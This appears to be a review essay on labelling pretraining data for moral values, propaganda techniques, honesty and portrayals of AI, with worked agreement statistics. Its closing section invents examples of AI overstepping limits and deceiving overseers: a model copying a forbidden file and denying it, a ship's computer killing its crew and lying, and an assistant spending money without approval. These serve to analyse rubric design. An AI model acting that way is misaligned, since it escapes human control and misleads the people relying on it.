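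Liu and colleagues used these values for two kinds of labels. For relevance, they used Qwen-3.6-27B to remove every example related to any of the 66 values from a dataset of instructions and answers, which left 19,748 neutral examples. For agreement, they labelled pairs of answers by whether one was clearly more in line with a given value than the other. There were enough pairs for 49 values, with 4,000 pairs each.

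They trained four base models on the neutral examples, then trained a separate copy of each on the pairs for each value. This consistently moved the models toward the intended value, which is indirect evidence that the agreement labels are at least partly valid. It is weaker evidence for the relevance labels, because every copy was first trained on the same neutral examples. The experiment also used conversations rather than web pages, so it doesn't show that a scorer could find the same values in a news article or a novel.

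Liu and colleagues also measured how training on one value changed a model's behavior on the others. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted these changes (a correlation of 0.05), while similarity between the model's internal activations predicted them better (0.45). A developer can't assume that two criteria with similar wording will have similar effects in training.

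Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, use a different list, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. They score each model and each human survey respondent on all ten, placing both in the same space. They propose continued pretraining on "curated corpora" if prompts, step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning all fail to move a model's score far enough.

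The space itself suggests a way to curate them. A developer could give each document ten scores $x_k$, choose a target profile $t_k$, and keep the documents with the smallest distance

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{10}(x_k - t_k)^2}$$

A train timetable expresses none of the ten values, but if it gets a middling score on each, it could end up closer to a moderate target than a passionate essay on tolerance would.

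The scores can also be doubtful when scorers agree. Zhang and colleagues had five models decide which values each survey question measures. All five models chose stimulation and conformity for a question about how important friends are in the respondent's life. Benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people close to us, seems a better fit, but Zhang and colleagues take the unanimous vote as a sign of high confidence.

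Liu and colleagues tested their labels by training on them, but the pretraining proposal has no comparable support. Zhang and colleagues recommended pretraining in only one of their 20 cases, the value of tradition in a Qwen model. In their validation, they counted this case as a success because less intensive methods fell short again on new data, not because training on selected documents had worked.

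### From posts to pages

A tweet usually has one author and makes one point, while a web page may include many authors and many points. For example, a museum's page about a massacre may reproduce a commander's order, which probably appeals to loyalty and authority, and a survivor's testimony, which expresses care. If a scorer labels the page with loyalty, authority and care, a developer can't tell from the labels that the museum condemns the order. The labels would also have to record who expresses each value and whether the page endorses it.

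False alarms also become more likely on longer pages. Suppose a developer splits a page into ten passages and gives the page every label that any passage gets. The models in Skorski and Landowska's evaluation had a false-alarm rate of 16.1%. At that rate, a page with no care content would have a more than 80% chance of getting the care label if errors in different passages were independent. They aren't fully independent, so the true figure is probably lower. Requiring several labelled passages would reduce the problem, but a long page with one important moral argument might then get no label.

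Scoring a whole page can help models identify moralizations, because Becker and colleagues found that missing context caused some of the models' false alarms. But an essay can introduce a value in its opening and make the related demand twenty paragraphs later. Models already missed some links between neighboring sentences, and if a classifier processes a page in chunks, the value and the demand may never appear in the same chunk.

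Classifiers fine-tuned for moral foundations often transfer poorly from one domain to another, according to Skorski and Landowska, which is a concern when a classifier trained on posts is used on other kinds of text. The news dataset's sources are closer to ordinary web pages, but its annotators agreed much less than those of the Twitter and Reddit corpora. Some of this gap may be because the news dataset used crowd workers instead of trained annotators.

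The choice of label can also change the mix of genres in a corpus. In the Moralization Corpus, 36% of passages from parliamentary debates are moralizations, compared with 5.5% of passages from non-fiction books. A developer who upsampled moralizations to give a model more moral content would mostly add speeches, opinion columns and interviews. They would less often add a history of slavery that recounts the events without moral comment.

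## Labelling propaganda, persuasion techniques and honesty

The Moralization Corpus records whether a writer uses a value to support a demand, but not whether the writer argues fairly. Research on propaganda comes closer to answering that question. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) quotes a 1938 definition under which propaganda is deliberately designed to influence people toward predetermined ends. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019) notes that intent is not easy to prove, so annotators look instead for techniques that propagandists typically use, such as name calling or a false choice between two options.

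Earlier datasets often gave every article the label of the outlet that published it. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) object that propagandistic outlets also run objective articles to gain credibility, and that respected outlets occasionally run propaganda. In their preliminary experiments, the average annotator was unlikely to recognize propaganda that matched her own beliefs, so they hired six professionals instead of crowd workers. The professionals annotated 451 articles, 372 of them from outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had classed as propagandistic.

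### Marking a passage

The annotators had a list of 18 techniques and a flowchart that first separates faulty reasoning from appeals to emotion. They were told to select the smallest stretch of text that contains a technique, to label the same words with several techniques if necessary, and to set aside their feelings about the message.

Suppose that a local campaign group writes: "The council's so-called safety experts are bleeding drivers dry. Either we tear down the speed camera on Mill Road or we hand this town over to bureaucrats for good." An annotator might mark four spans:

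| Span | Technique | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "so-called safety experts" | Doubt | Questions the experts' credibility |
| "bleeding drivers dry" | Loaded language | Uses strongly emotional words for fines |
| The whole second sentence | Black-and-white fallacy | Leaves out other options, such as lower fines |
| "bureaucrats" | Name calling | Gives the council a label that readers dislike |

Another careful annotator could label the first span as name calling, add exaggeration to the second, and leave "bureaucrats" unlabelled because council employees arguably are bureaucrats.

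To compare a program's spans with the reference spans, Da San Martino and colleagues give partial credit for overlap. If $S$ is the set of predicted spans and $T$ the set of reference spans, then

$$P = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s,t}\frac{|s\cap t|}{|s|}\,\delta(s,t), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{s,t}\frac{|s\cap t|}{|t|}\,\delta(s,t)$$

where lengths are in characters and $\delta$ is 1 if the two spans have the same technique and 0 otherwise. Say a program marks only "bleeding" as loaded language and the second sentence as a black-and-white fallacy. Both predictions lie fully inside a matching reference span, so precision is 1. "Bleeding" covers 8 of the 20 characters in its reference span, so recall is (0.4 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.35, and F1 is 0.52. The program loses far more for the two spans it missed than for the one it cut short.

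### Agreement before and after discussion

Two annotators first worked through each article independently. They then met with a third person, the consolidator, to discuss every instance and settle on final labels. Da San Martino and colleagues measured agreement with gamma, a statistic for tasks in which people must both find a passage and label it. The values below are for spans alone, with the stricter values for spans and techniques together in parentheses:

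| Team | Between the two annotators, before discussion | First annotator and final labels | Second annotator and final labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 (0.24) | 0.58 (0.54) | 0.74 (0.72) |
| 2 | 0.34 (0.28) | 0.76 (0.74) | 0.42 (0.39) |

Da San Martino and colleagues call the agreement in the first column low, even though gamma is a pessimistic measure. Each annotator helped write the final labels, so the other two columns mostly measure how much of a person's first attempt remained after the meeting, not whether the annotators came to agree more. The same is true of the average of 0.6 in the 2020 corpus, and of the figures of 0.546 for Arabic and 0.535 for English that *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) reports for a newer collection of news and social media text. None of these figures measures how closely a second team would reproduce the labels.

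Adding the technique to the comparison lowered gamma by only 0.06, so annotators rarely seem to have marked the same words but disagreed about the technique. The main problem was that one annotator missed passages the other had marked. Of the 11,122 instances that only one annotator had marked, 5,921 were kept in the final labels. The finished corpus has 7,485 instances, so up to four fifths of them may come from passages that one of the two professionals missed at first. Some passages that both missed presumably remain unlabelled, as in the Moralization Corpus before its second review.

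More training might help. For *Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles* (2025), nine annotators familiar with Indian politics attended an orientation, received a manual with examples and labelled a pilot set. They began the main annotation only once their labels were consistent. This should help with unclear definitions, but perhaps less with oversights, since annotators can easily miss a loaded word that they would have used themselves.

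The techniques also differ widely in frequency. Annotators found 2,547 instances of loaded language in the 2019 corpus, 1,294 of name calling, and only 15 straw men (distorted versions of an opponent's view). For the 2020 competition, the organizers merged straw man with whataboutism and red herring because all three divert attention from the argument. They also merged bandwagon, which recommends an idea because it is popular, with reductio ad Hitlerum, which condemns an idea because hated people like it. They dropped deliberate vagueness, which left 14 techniques.

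SemEval-2023 Task 3 extended the approach to 23 techniques and to news in nine languages. According to *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* (2024), loaded language, name calling and doubt made up 51% of the instances in its training data, and seven techniques made up less than 2% each. One of the 23 techniques is "appeal to values". A plea for equal pay that cites the constitution's guarantee of equality might therefore count as a persuasion technique in the SemEval corpus and a moralization in the other.

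### Quotation and outside knowledge

A technique label doesn't record who used the technique. In one example from the 2019 and 2020 papers, an article only reports that Donald Trump tweeted "BUILD THE WALL!", but annotators still marked it as a slogan. A newspaper that quotes a demagogue to criticize him therefore gets the same labels as the demagogue's own website. Mendu and colleagues had the same problem with reporting pages.

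The list is supposed to include only techniques that an annotator can recognize without consulting other sources, so it leaves out card stacking, the selective presentation of facts. But several techniques on the list also require outside knowledge. In an example from 2020, Trump's statement that the coronavirus risk to Americans "remains very low" is marked as minimization. That label is correct only if the risk was higher than he said, which an annotator can't tell from the sentence. To label causal oversimplification, an annotator likewise has to know that an event had several causes.

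Scoring web pages also requires a way to turn labelled spans into a page score. Kmainasi and colleagues count a text as propagandistic if it contains at least one technique, and by that rule 28% of their English texts, mostly single news sentences, are propaganda. As with moral labels, a long page has many chances to contain at least one technique, so the rule would flag a large share of ordinary journalism. A developer would do better to use the density of techniques, or to count only some of them.

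### How well models find techniques

In the 2020 competition, the best of 35 systems reached an F1 of 51.6% at finding spans. The organizers later found a scoring bug that changed the ranking only slightly. In a separate task, the systems received the spans and only had to name the technique. The winner was right 62% of the time. Its F1 was 77% for loaded language and 74% for name calling, but 25% for the group that includes straw men and 8% for the group that includes bandwagon. The rarest techniques were among the hardest to identify, and are also the ones a developer who cares about honest argument would most want to find.

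*Legend at ArAIEval Shared Task* (2023) reports that the leading system at SemEval-2023 had an F1 of 36% to 55% in languages included in its training data and 26% to 45% in languages that were not.

Kmainasi and colleagues tested newer models on the easiest version of the task, which is to say whether a text contains any technique at all. The table gives their macro F1:

| Scorer | Arabic | English |
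|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.499 | 0.470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.646 | 0.657 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.672 | 0.437 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.439 | 0.683 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on the corpus | 0.763 | 0.735 |

The best prompted model in each language, Arabic or English, did worse than a coin toss in the other. GPT-5 was steady across the two languages, but small open models beat it in both. Newer models may do better. Scores generally fell further when the models had to name the technique or find the exact words.

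I don't think these results show that GPT-5 can't recognize loaded language. The annotators had to judge how emotional a word like "crackdown" must be to count, and the definitions in the prompt don't specify that threshold. Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of their decisions teaches a model the threshold, which is probably why a small fine-tuned model does better. Its advantage could easily shrink on a corpus whose annotators used a different threshold.

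### Judging the whole article

Annotators can judge the purpose of a whole article instead of first marking its techniques. *Towards Detecting Harmful Agendas in News Articles* (Subbiah, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023) separates three questions: whether an article relies on false information, whether its author knowingly deceives the reader, and why. The researchers focus on the third because they think the agenda determines how much harm an article does.

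Their annotators were students of journalism, political science or language processing. They read each article's title and roughly its first 1,700 characters, and had to assume that it contained some false claims. They then rated from 1 to 5 whether the article advanced a harmful agenda. They could partly interpret this term for themselves, but had to consider whether the article might promote a harmful action or a strong negative belief about a person or group. Finally, they labelled features such as clickbait, hate speech, conspiracy theory and propaganda, with one to three supporting passages for each. The dataset has 506 articles and 882 feature labels.

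The features are meant to explain the score, so that a reviewer can quickly see why the detector flagged an article. Subbiah and colleagues fear that an unexplained detector could censor legitimate speech. To check agreement, they had at least two graduate students (3.4 on average) label each of 90 further articles. The students agreed more on the score for a harmful agenda (Cronbach's alpha 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.84) than on the features meant to explain it (0.53, 0.35 to 0.67).

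One explanation is that people form an overall impression of an article and agree on it without agreeing on the reasons. If so, a reviewer could get a fairly dependable score with reasons that another annotator would have rejected.

The definitions may also be too loose. Propaganda here means promoting a particular political cause or perspective, which covers any opinion column, and political bias means slanting information toward one. Subbiah and colleagues left political bias out of their model because its relation to harm was too complicated. An annotator who takes the definition of propaganda literally will label some articles propaganda that a colleague with a narrower idea of the word will not. Da San Martino and colleagues use a much narrower test, so the two projects' "propaganda" labels measure different things.

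Part of the gap could come from the test itself. A five-point scale lets people express small differences that a yes-or-no label hides. The test also used only ten articles per feature, five from sources known for that feature and five chosen at random. The published figure pools all the features, so it could hide strong agreement about hate speech and almost none about clickbait.

### What Cronbach's alpha cannot show

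Psychologists developed Cronbach's alpha to check whether the questions in a test measure the same thing. When annotators take the place of questions, the formula is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of annotators, $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of annotator $j$'s scores across the articles, and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the articles' total scores. If the annotators rank the articles similarly, their high scores fall on the same articles, the totals spread out and alpha rises.

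Alpha doesn't require annotators to give the same scores. If one annotator rates three articles 1, 2 and 3, and another rates them 3, 4 and 5, each set of scores has a variance of 1 and the totals of 4, 6 and 8 have a variance of 4. Alpha is then 2 × (1 − 2/4) = 1, a perfect score. But Subbiah and colleagues count scores of 4 and 5 as harmful, so the first annotator would flag no articles and the second would flag two. For a developer who filters at a threshold, that difference matters more than whether the annotators rank the articles in the same order.

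Alpha also rises with the number of annotators. If we treat every article as having 3.4 annotators with equal variances, an alpha of 0.78 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.51 between two people, and an alpha of 0.53 corresponds to about 0.25. With ten annotators per article, the same correlation of 0.25 would give an alpha of 0.77, nearly equal to the agenda score's 0.78, although no individual annotator would be more reliable. It also makes little sense to compare 0.78 with the gamma of 0.30 for propaganda spans and conclude that whole articles are easier to judge, because rating an article and finding an unknown number of passages in it are different tasks. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) rightly sorts agreement measures by type of task.

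A high alpha also doesn't show that the annotators are right. Subbiah and colleagues give the example of a text that denies God's existence, which a devout believer might consider harmful disinformation but most of American society would consider an opinion. Annotators who all shared the believer's view could reach a very high alpha.

The features partly predict the agenda score. A simple linear model using the annotators' own feature labels correctly classified 76.7% of articles as harmful or benign, compared with 58.4% for always guessing benign. But the annotators labelled the features right after giving the score, so they may have chosen features partly to justify it. When a program predicted the features instead, accuracy was only about 60%.

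The model's weights are also worrying, because hate speech (1.76) and negative sentiment (1.55) counted most toward a harmful agenda, while junk science (0.22) hardly counted. Negative sentiment only means that an article evokes negative emotions, so an accurate report of a famine would score as more harmful than a cheerful article promoting apple cider vinegar as a cure-all. Subbiah and colleagues discourage any real-world use of the detector for now and say it should be paired with fact-checking.

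### Truth, honesty, calibration, sourcing and tone

A developer who wants a corpus to exemplify "honest argument" could mean several things. A statement is true if it matches the facts, while a writer is honest if they believe what they say and aren't trying to mislead. A writer is calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so about 80% of the claims they call 80% likely turn out to be true. A page is well sourced if it tells readers where its claims come from and the sources support those claims. Neutrality of tone concerns only the wording.

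Here are four invented pages about the camera on Mill Road:

- **A sincere error.** A retired nurse writes on her blog that crashes fell from 40 to 12 in the year after the council installed the camera, so it probably helped. She links to the council's figures but has read the wrong row. Crashes fell to 25.
- **A deceptive page made of true statements.** The camera's manufacturer reports that crashes fell from 40 to 25 and links to the same figures. It knows that a new bypass had taken much of the traffic away and that crashes fell just as much on nearby roads without cameras, but it mentions neither.
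- **An honest polemic.** A man whose daughter died on Mill Road calls the councillors cowards with blood on their hands for refusing a second camera. He gives the right figures with a link, mentions the bypass, and admits that he can't prove a camera would have saved her.
- **A neutral-sounding fabrication.** A site that looks like a news agency reports that a university team studied 214 speed cameras and found 18% more crashes near them. The site's owner made up the study.

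| Page | Facts true | Writer honest | Confidence fits the evidence | Real, supporting source | Neutral tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | No | Yes | Roughly | Real, but contradicts her | Yes |
| Manufacturer | Yes | No | No, by implication | Yes | Yes |
| Father | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fake agency | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A scorer can judge tone from the page alone. It can also check whether the page names sources and whether its conclusions go beyond its evidence. These checks are a rough substitute for measuring calibration, which would require many claims by the same writer, each with a stated confidence and a known outcome. Few web pages provide that.

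The nurse's mistake isn't visible on her page, but anyone who follows her link can find it. The fabrication is harder to confirm, because failing to find a study doesn't prove that it doesn't exist. The problem with the manufacturer's page is the hardest to find, because every sentence passes a fact-check. A checker would have to ask about traffic and other roads, and nothing on the page suggests doing so.

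A scorer that has only the text of the manufacturer's page can't tell whether the company was being dishonest, even if it checks every fact perfectly. The marketing department could have published the same words in good faith if it had never heard of the bypass. An internal email might settle the matter, but a pretraining corpus doesn't include the company's emails.

Annotators labelling propaganda techniques would mark the father's page for name calling and loaded language. They would probably find nothing on the other three, since the manufacturer's trick is card stacking, which the list excludes. The score would measure heated language reasonably well but honesty badly, so a developer who deleted pages with many techniques would lose the father's page and keep the fabrication.

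### Credibility criteria in document rubrics

*A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* (2024) reviews datasets of persuasion techniques among others, which makes sense if a technique is one of several clues to credibility. Web-document rubrics have criteria that sound more direct, such as accuracy, which DataMan and *Edu-QuRating* both score. Both use a model to assign the score from the text and what the model learned in training. The model can recognize a famous falsehood, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, but its training data presumably didn't include the crash figures for Mill Road. DataMan's small check against human annotators doesn't solve this problem, because the annotators may have had no better access to the facts than the model.

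A more defensible rubric would separately label a page's tone, whether it gives sources, and how well its conclusion matches the evidence on the page. It would let the scorer answer "can't tell" for truth and would leave out intent. A developer could then look up the claims on a small sample of pages to see how often those labelled "well sourced" are accurate. Without that check, a model might well give the fake agency's report a higher accuracy score than the father's page, because the report contains exact numbers and a university study, as accurate pages usually do.

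## Coding how news and online posts portray AI

Propaganda and credibility labels don't indicate whether a page portrays AI as a useful tool or a threat. Media researchers have coded AI discourse (text that discusses or depicts AI systems, in fact or in fiction) for years, mostly to track public opinion. Their work helps rubric writers because it shows where coders agree and disagree.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

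*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) examines the New York Times from 1986 to 2016. From more than 3 million articles, Fast and Horvitz kept only the just over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". "Robot" brought in many irrelevant paragraphs, which they planned to remove later.

They chose paragraphs because whole articles take a long time to annotate and workers easily miss the relevant passage, while single sentences often lack context. In one of their examples, a paragraph praises AI's potential and then warns that a link with weapons could hold back "its" advancement. A worker who saw only the second sentence wouldn't know what "its" referred to.

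Three crowd workers rated each paragraph on five-point scales for how closely it related to AI and how pessimistic or optimistic it was about AI's future. They also answered yes or no for a list of specific hopes and concerns. The hopes included better healthcare, better education and easier work. The concerns included loss of control over powerful AI, lost jobs, military uses, machines without ethics, and slow progress. Optimism about AI differs from ordinary sentiment. For example, a sad paragraph about a patient whom an AI diagnosis could have saved would be optimistic about AI.

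To keep quality up, Fast and Horvitz gave the workers examples and hired only those with Amazon's "Masters" status. The workers agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph related to AI, and 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic. The 70% figure is weaker than it looks because optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. If 70% of the ratings were optimistic, two workers guessing in that proportion would agree 58% of the time, and 70% agreement would mean a kappa of only about 0.29. This conversion is rough because Fast and Horvitz don't explain how they counted agreement.

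For the yes-or-no labels, Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many of the three workers must mark a concern before it counted. They examined every paragraph that at least one worker had marked for military applications:

| Votes required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Recall with one vote is 1.00 by construction, because the check left out paragraphs that all three workers had missed. Of the paragraphs that expressed the concern, 41% had only one vote. Fast and Horvitz chose to require only one vote because many concerns were rare (loss of control came up only 231 times in thirty years). That makes sense for killer drones, but they didn't test the rule on vaguer concerns such as AI's lack of ethics, where workers probably mark more paragraphs by mistake.

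Coverage of AI fell after 1987, when enthusiasm for the field collapsed, and rose steeply from 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones throughout. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Worries about jobs and ethics also grew, as did hopes for healthcare and education, while complaints about slow progress peaked in 1988. The ratio of optimism to pessimism alone would show almost none of these changes.

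The rise in fears about control has more than one possible explanation. Fast and Horvitz's definition of the concern mentions Skynet, a fictional computer network, and the film *Ex Machina*, so a film review could count alongside a scientist's warning. An article also counted if one worker marked one of its paragraphs, so longer articles about AI would raise the figures even if their tone didn't change. Fast and Horvitz also trained a classifier on the newspaper labels and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015. The classifier, which had 80% precision on 100 posts, showed a similar rise. This makes it less likely that the trend was limited to one newspaper, but the Reddit posts may also have been about films.

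### Danger before and after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examines the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI in 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites. The articles cover the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022.

A program labelled these sentences with semantic frames, which are standard descriptions of situations and the roles in them. For example, in "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" evokes the Warning frame, with the artists as speaker and the use of the images as topic. Researchers can therefore find sentences in which AI has a particular role, which a keyword search can't do.

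Frames related to danger rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames, and the share of Warning frames about tripled. But a sentence can mention danger without presenting AI as its source, as when it describes a bank using AI to stop fraud. Two coders therefore read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. They marked a sentence negative if AI was the source of danger, positive if AI was used against it, and neutral if the risk was unclear or the sentence was balanced. The share marked negative rose from 35% to 64% for one coder and from 31% to 67.5% for the other.

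The coders' raw agreement rose from 78.5% to 81.5%, yet kappa fell from 0.675 to 0.637. To see why, one can solve the formula for kappa for the agreement expected by chance:

$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa}$$

Before the launch, this gives (0.785 − 0.675) / (1 − 0.675) = 0.110 / 0.325, or about 34%. After the launch, it gives 0.178 / 0.363, or about 49%. In the published counts, the coders at first spread the sentences fairly evenly over the three categories, so chance agreement was close to a third. It rose because one coder later marked 128 of the 200 sentences negative and the other marked 135. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on "negative" alone 43% of the time.

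Kappa fell because the sentences had become more one-sided. The coders disagreed on 37 of them, down from 43. At the earlier level of chance agreement, their 81.5% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72. The lower kappa therefore doesn't show that the coders got worse, though a difference of six sentences is too small to show that they improved.

Both figures also leave out a disagreement that matters for a rubric. When the coders sorted the sentences into finer groups, one put 16 of the 200 earlier sentences into a group for danger in fiction or in text that someone had prompted an AI to write. The other put none there, but had 24 more sentences under "inconclusive or balanced". Both groups belong to the neutral category, so this difference doesn't affect the kappa of 0.675. A developer who wanted to treat stories differently from warnings would need the finer label, which only one coder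 used.

### What counts as humanlike

Ryazanov and colleagues also looked at anthropomorphism, the use of human terms for AI. They searched for sentences in which AI thinks, speaks or has a similar role. The coders read all 190 such sentences from before the launch and 200 of the 1,011 from after it, and sorted them into four levels:

- no anthropomorphism, or an unclear sentence
- established terms, such as "machine learning"
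- human terms for a task, such as "AI said"
- strong anthropomorphism, which implies thought, feeling or human likeness

Agreement was lower than for danger, at 65% for sentences from before the launch (kappa 0.545) and 59.5% for those from after it (kappa 0.425). The kappa calculated from the published category totals is about 0.50 for the pre-launch sentences, so the reported 0.545 may be slightly too high.

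Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the coders' professions. The computer scientist more often chose the lower two levels, while the social scientist more often chose the upper two. This explanation is plausible for sentences like "the AI can learn from discussing things with humans", where a computer scientist may read "learn" as a technical term. But there was only one coder from each field, so the disagreement could also reflect differences between the two individuals. The explanation also doesn't fit every label. In the later sample, the computer scientist found emotions or emotionally charged actions in 21 sentences, and the social scientist found them in only 2.

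The coders did better with a pattern that was easy to recognize. Before the launch, many articles used image generators to show "what AI thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age. One coder put 42 of the 190 sentences in this group, and the other put 48.

A program can also score anthropomorphism without any coders. *AI as We Describe It* (2025), a study of how people discuss language models in health, hides the AI's name in each sentence and has another model predict what belongs in the gap. The score is

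$$A = \log p_h - \log p_n$$

where $p_h$ is the probability that the model gives to human pronouns ("he", "she") in the gap, and $p_n$ is the probability that it gives to non-human ones ("it"). "ChatGPT comforted the patient" would probably get a positive score, because people usually do the comforting. But "ChatGPT doesn't understand your symptoms" could also score high, although its writer denies that the system has a human ability. The semantic frames have the same limitation, and Ryazanov and colleagues are careful to claim only that they measure language, not what writers believe about AI.

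Prompted models can find phrases that humanize AI quite well in simple texts. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), survey participants described a picture of a chatbot conversation in a few sentences, and a model marked the anthropomorphic phrases. The model had 94% precision and 92% recall in a manual check of 100 descriptions. News sentences are more varied, and grading how strongly a phrase humanizes AI is harder than finding it.

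### Language models as coders

For media coding in general, the best models seem to perform about as well as people who are new to a task. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) tested models on identifying news frames, the angles from which articles present an issue. Claude's kappa against the reference labels was just above 0.6, similar to the human coders' in their first round, but the human coders improved in their second. Open models scored between 0.45 and 0.52.

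*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) used a model to classify Reddit posts as positive, neutral or negative toward the AI system they mentioned. The test set contained 50 posts from each class predicted by a simple prompt. Three people labelled these 150 posts, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71. By majority vote, 26 posts were positive, 42 negative and 82 neutral. The simple prompt had therefore labelled as positive or negative at least 32 posts that most annotators considered neutral.

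The final prompt makes neutral the default. Announcements, requests for help, jokes and excitement about trying a new model are neutral unless the writer reports a good or bad experience. The scorer must also not mistake marketing language for the writer's opinion. With this prompt, the model reached a weighted F1 of 0.82 against the majority labels, but it still labelled 57% of the test posts positive or negative, compared with 45% for the annotators. The published totals for all posts, 38% negative and 20% positive, may therefore overstate how opinionated Reddit users are.

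These labels are also hard to interpret as portrayals of AI. The negative share rose by 16 points after the release of DeepSeek R1, largely because new users ran into outages and access problems. It rose by 10 points after GPT-5, partly because users missed GPT-4o, which some had treated as a companion. The same negative label could go to someone grieving for a lost companion, who wants more of the technology, and to someone who fears AI and wants less of it.

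*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to code 24,189 passages that mentioned AI, taken from UK companies' annual reports. The model first assigned each mention one or more types, such as adoption, risk, past harm, or the name of a vendor. It then sorted risks into ten categories, including cybersecurity, regulation and effects on workers.

Jaworski and Sutton tested the model on 474 passages that a person had labelled, using the same overlap measure that Idahl and colleagues used for properties with several labels. The average overlap was 0.73 for the type of mention but only 0.33 for the type of risk. If the person chooses cybersecurity and the model chooses cybersecurity, regulation and reputation, the overlap is 1/3, so a low figure doesn't always mean that the two chose different risks. Jaworski and Sutton think that much of the gap comes from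 the model adding labels, many of them valid. They may be right, but they had only one annotator, so we can't tell how far two people would have agreed.

The annotator's labels may also favor the model. Jaworski and Sutton reviewed every passage where the annotator and the model disagreed, and corrected the reference labels when necessary. They didn't review the passages where the two agreed, so the corrections could raise the measured agreement but not lower it.

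The model performed worst on the past harm label. It applied the label to 40 passages in the test set and was wrong every time, although the prompt limits the label to harm that has already occurred. The full collection has only nine passages with this label, so the test presumably used a different version of the classifier. A manual review found that five of the nine described real incidents.

### Six questions for a portrayal rubric

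The disagreements in these studies suggest that a rubric should ask several questions separately:

1. **Is AI the subject?** A keyword isn't enough. Jaworski and Sutton found that "ML" can stand for megalitres in a water company's report, and that "LLM" can be a director's law degree.
2. **Is it fact, forecast or fiction?** A loss-of-control label that covers both *Ex Machina* and a scientist's warning can't separate them. A risk that may occur also needs a different label from an incident that did.
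3. **Is the AI a tool or an agent?** Jaworski and Sutton call a system agentic only if it acts without leaving the decision to a person. This is probably easier to code than anthropomorphism, because it depends on what the system does and less on the writer's choice of verbs.
4. **What does the AI do?** It might diagnose a patient, deceive a user or accept being switched off. The scorer also has to check that the text attributes the act to AI. In 2025, 41% of the annual reports mentioned some AI risk, but only 30% explicitly named AI as the cause.
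5. **Does the text approve, and of what?** A writer can condemn one system's behavior and still welcome AI in general. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), a dataset of 12,924 news articles, labels each story's moral separately from its valence (how positive or negative it is).
6. **Who is responsible?** The text might blame the developer, the user, the machine or nobody.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) provides some independent support for this list. It draws on newspaper articles, tweets and 57 interviews with AI professionals. Two of the three main debates it identifies are whether AI is a tool or something closer to a mind, and whether to slow AI development or speed it up. It also finds that people struggle to assign responsibility for AI's effects. None of the coding schemes above has a label for responsibility, so it isn't known how well coders would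 agree on it.

Three invented documents show how the answers can differ:

- **A safety paper.** Researchers report that a language model copied a forbidden file in 12 of 100 trials and then told its testers that it hadn't. They trace the behavior to their own training method and propose a fix.
- **A novel.** A mining company orders a ship's computer to protect the cargo at any cost. The computer cuts off the crew's air and lies about the cause.
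- **An advertisement.** A company promises that its home assistant will read your messages and buy whatever you need without bothering you for approval.

| Question | Safety paper | Novel | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI the subject? | Yes | Yes, along with the crew | Yes |
| Fact, forecast or fiction? | Fact | Fiction | Presented as fact, perhaps partly a forecast |
| Tool or agent? | Agent | Agent | Agent, sold as a tool |
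| What does the AI do? | Disobeys and deceives | Kills and deceives | Spends money without asking |
| Does the text approve of this? | No | No | Yes |
| Who is responsible? | The researchers | The company and the computer | Nobody |

On a single scale from negative to positive, the paper and the novel would both score near the bottom and the advertisement near the top. A developer who deleted the negative documents would keep the advertisement but lose the paper's account of a real failure and its remedy. Yet a developer who worries that a model may pick up behavior from the AI systems it reads about, which the Alignment Pretraining experiment investigates, has reason to examine the advertisement more closely, because it is the only one of the three that recommends an AI acting without permission.

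The scale can also score a page too low. A sad story about a robot that lets its engineers switch it off could get a low score for its mood, although the robot does what the developer would want a model to do. A middle score could mean that a page weighs hopes against fears, describes AI without judging it, or barely mentions AI.

With six separate answers, the developer could keep factual reports of bad behavior, sample novels with hostile machines less often, and have a person review accounts that approve of unsupervised action. If a document describes several AI systems, the scorer should answer questions 3 to 6 for each one, since a novel may contain both a loyal robot and a murderous computer.

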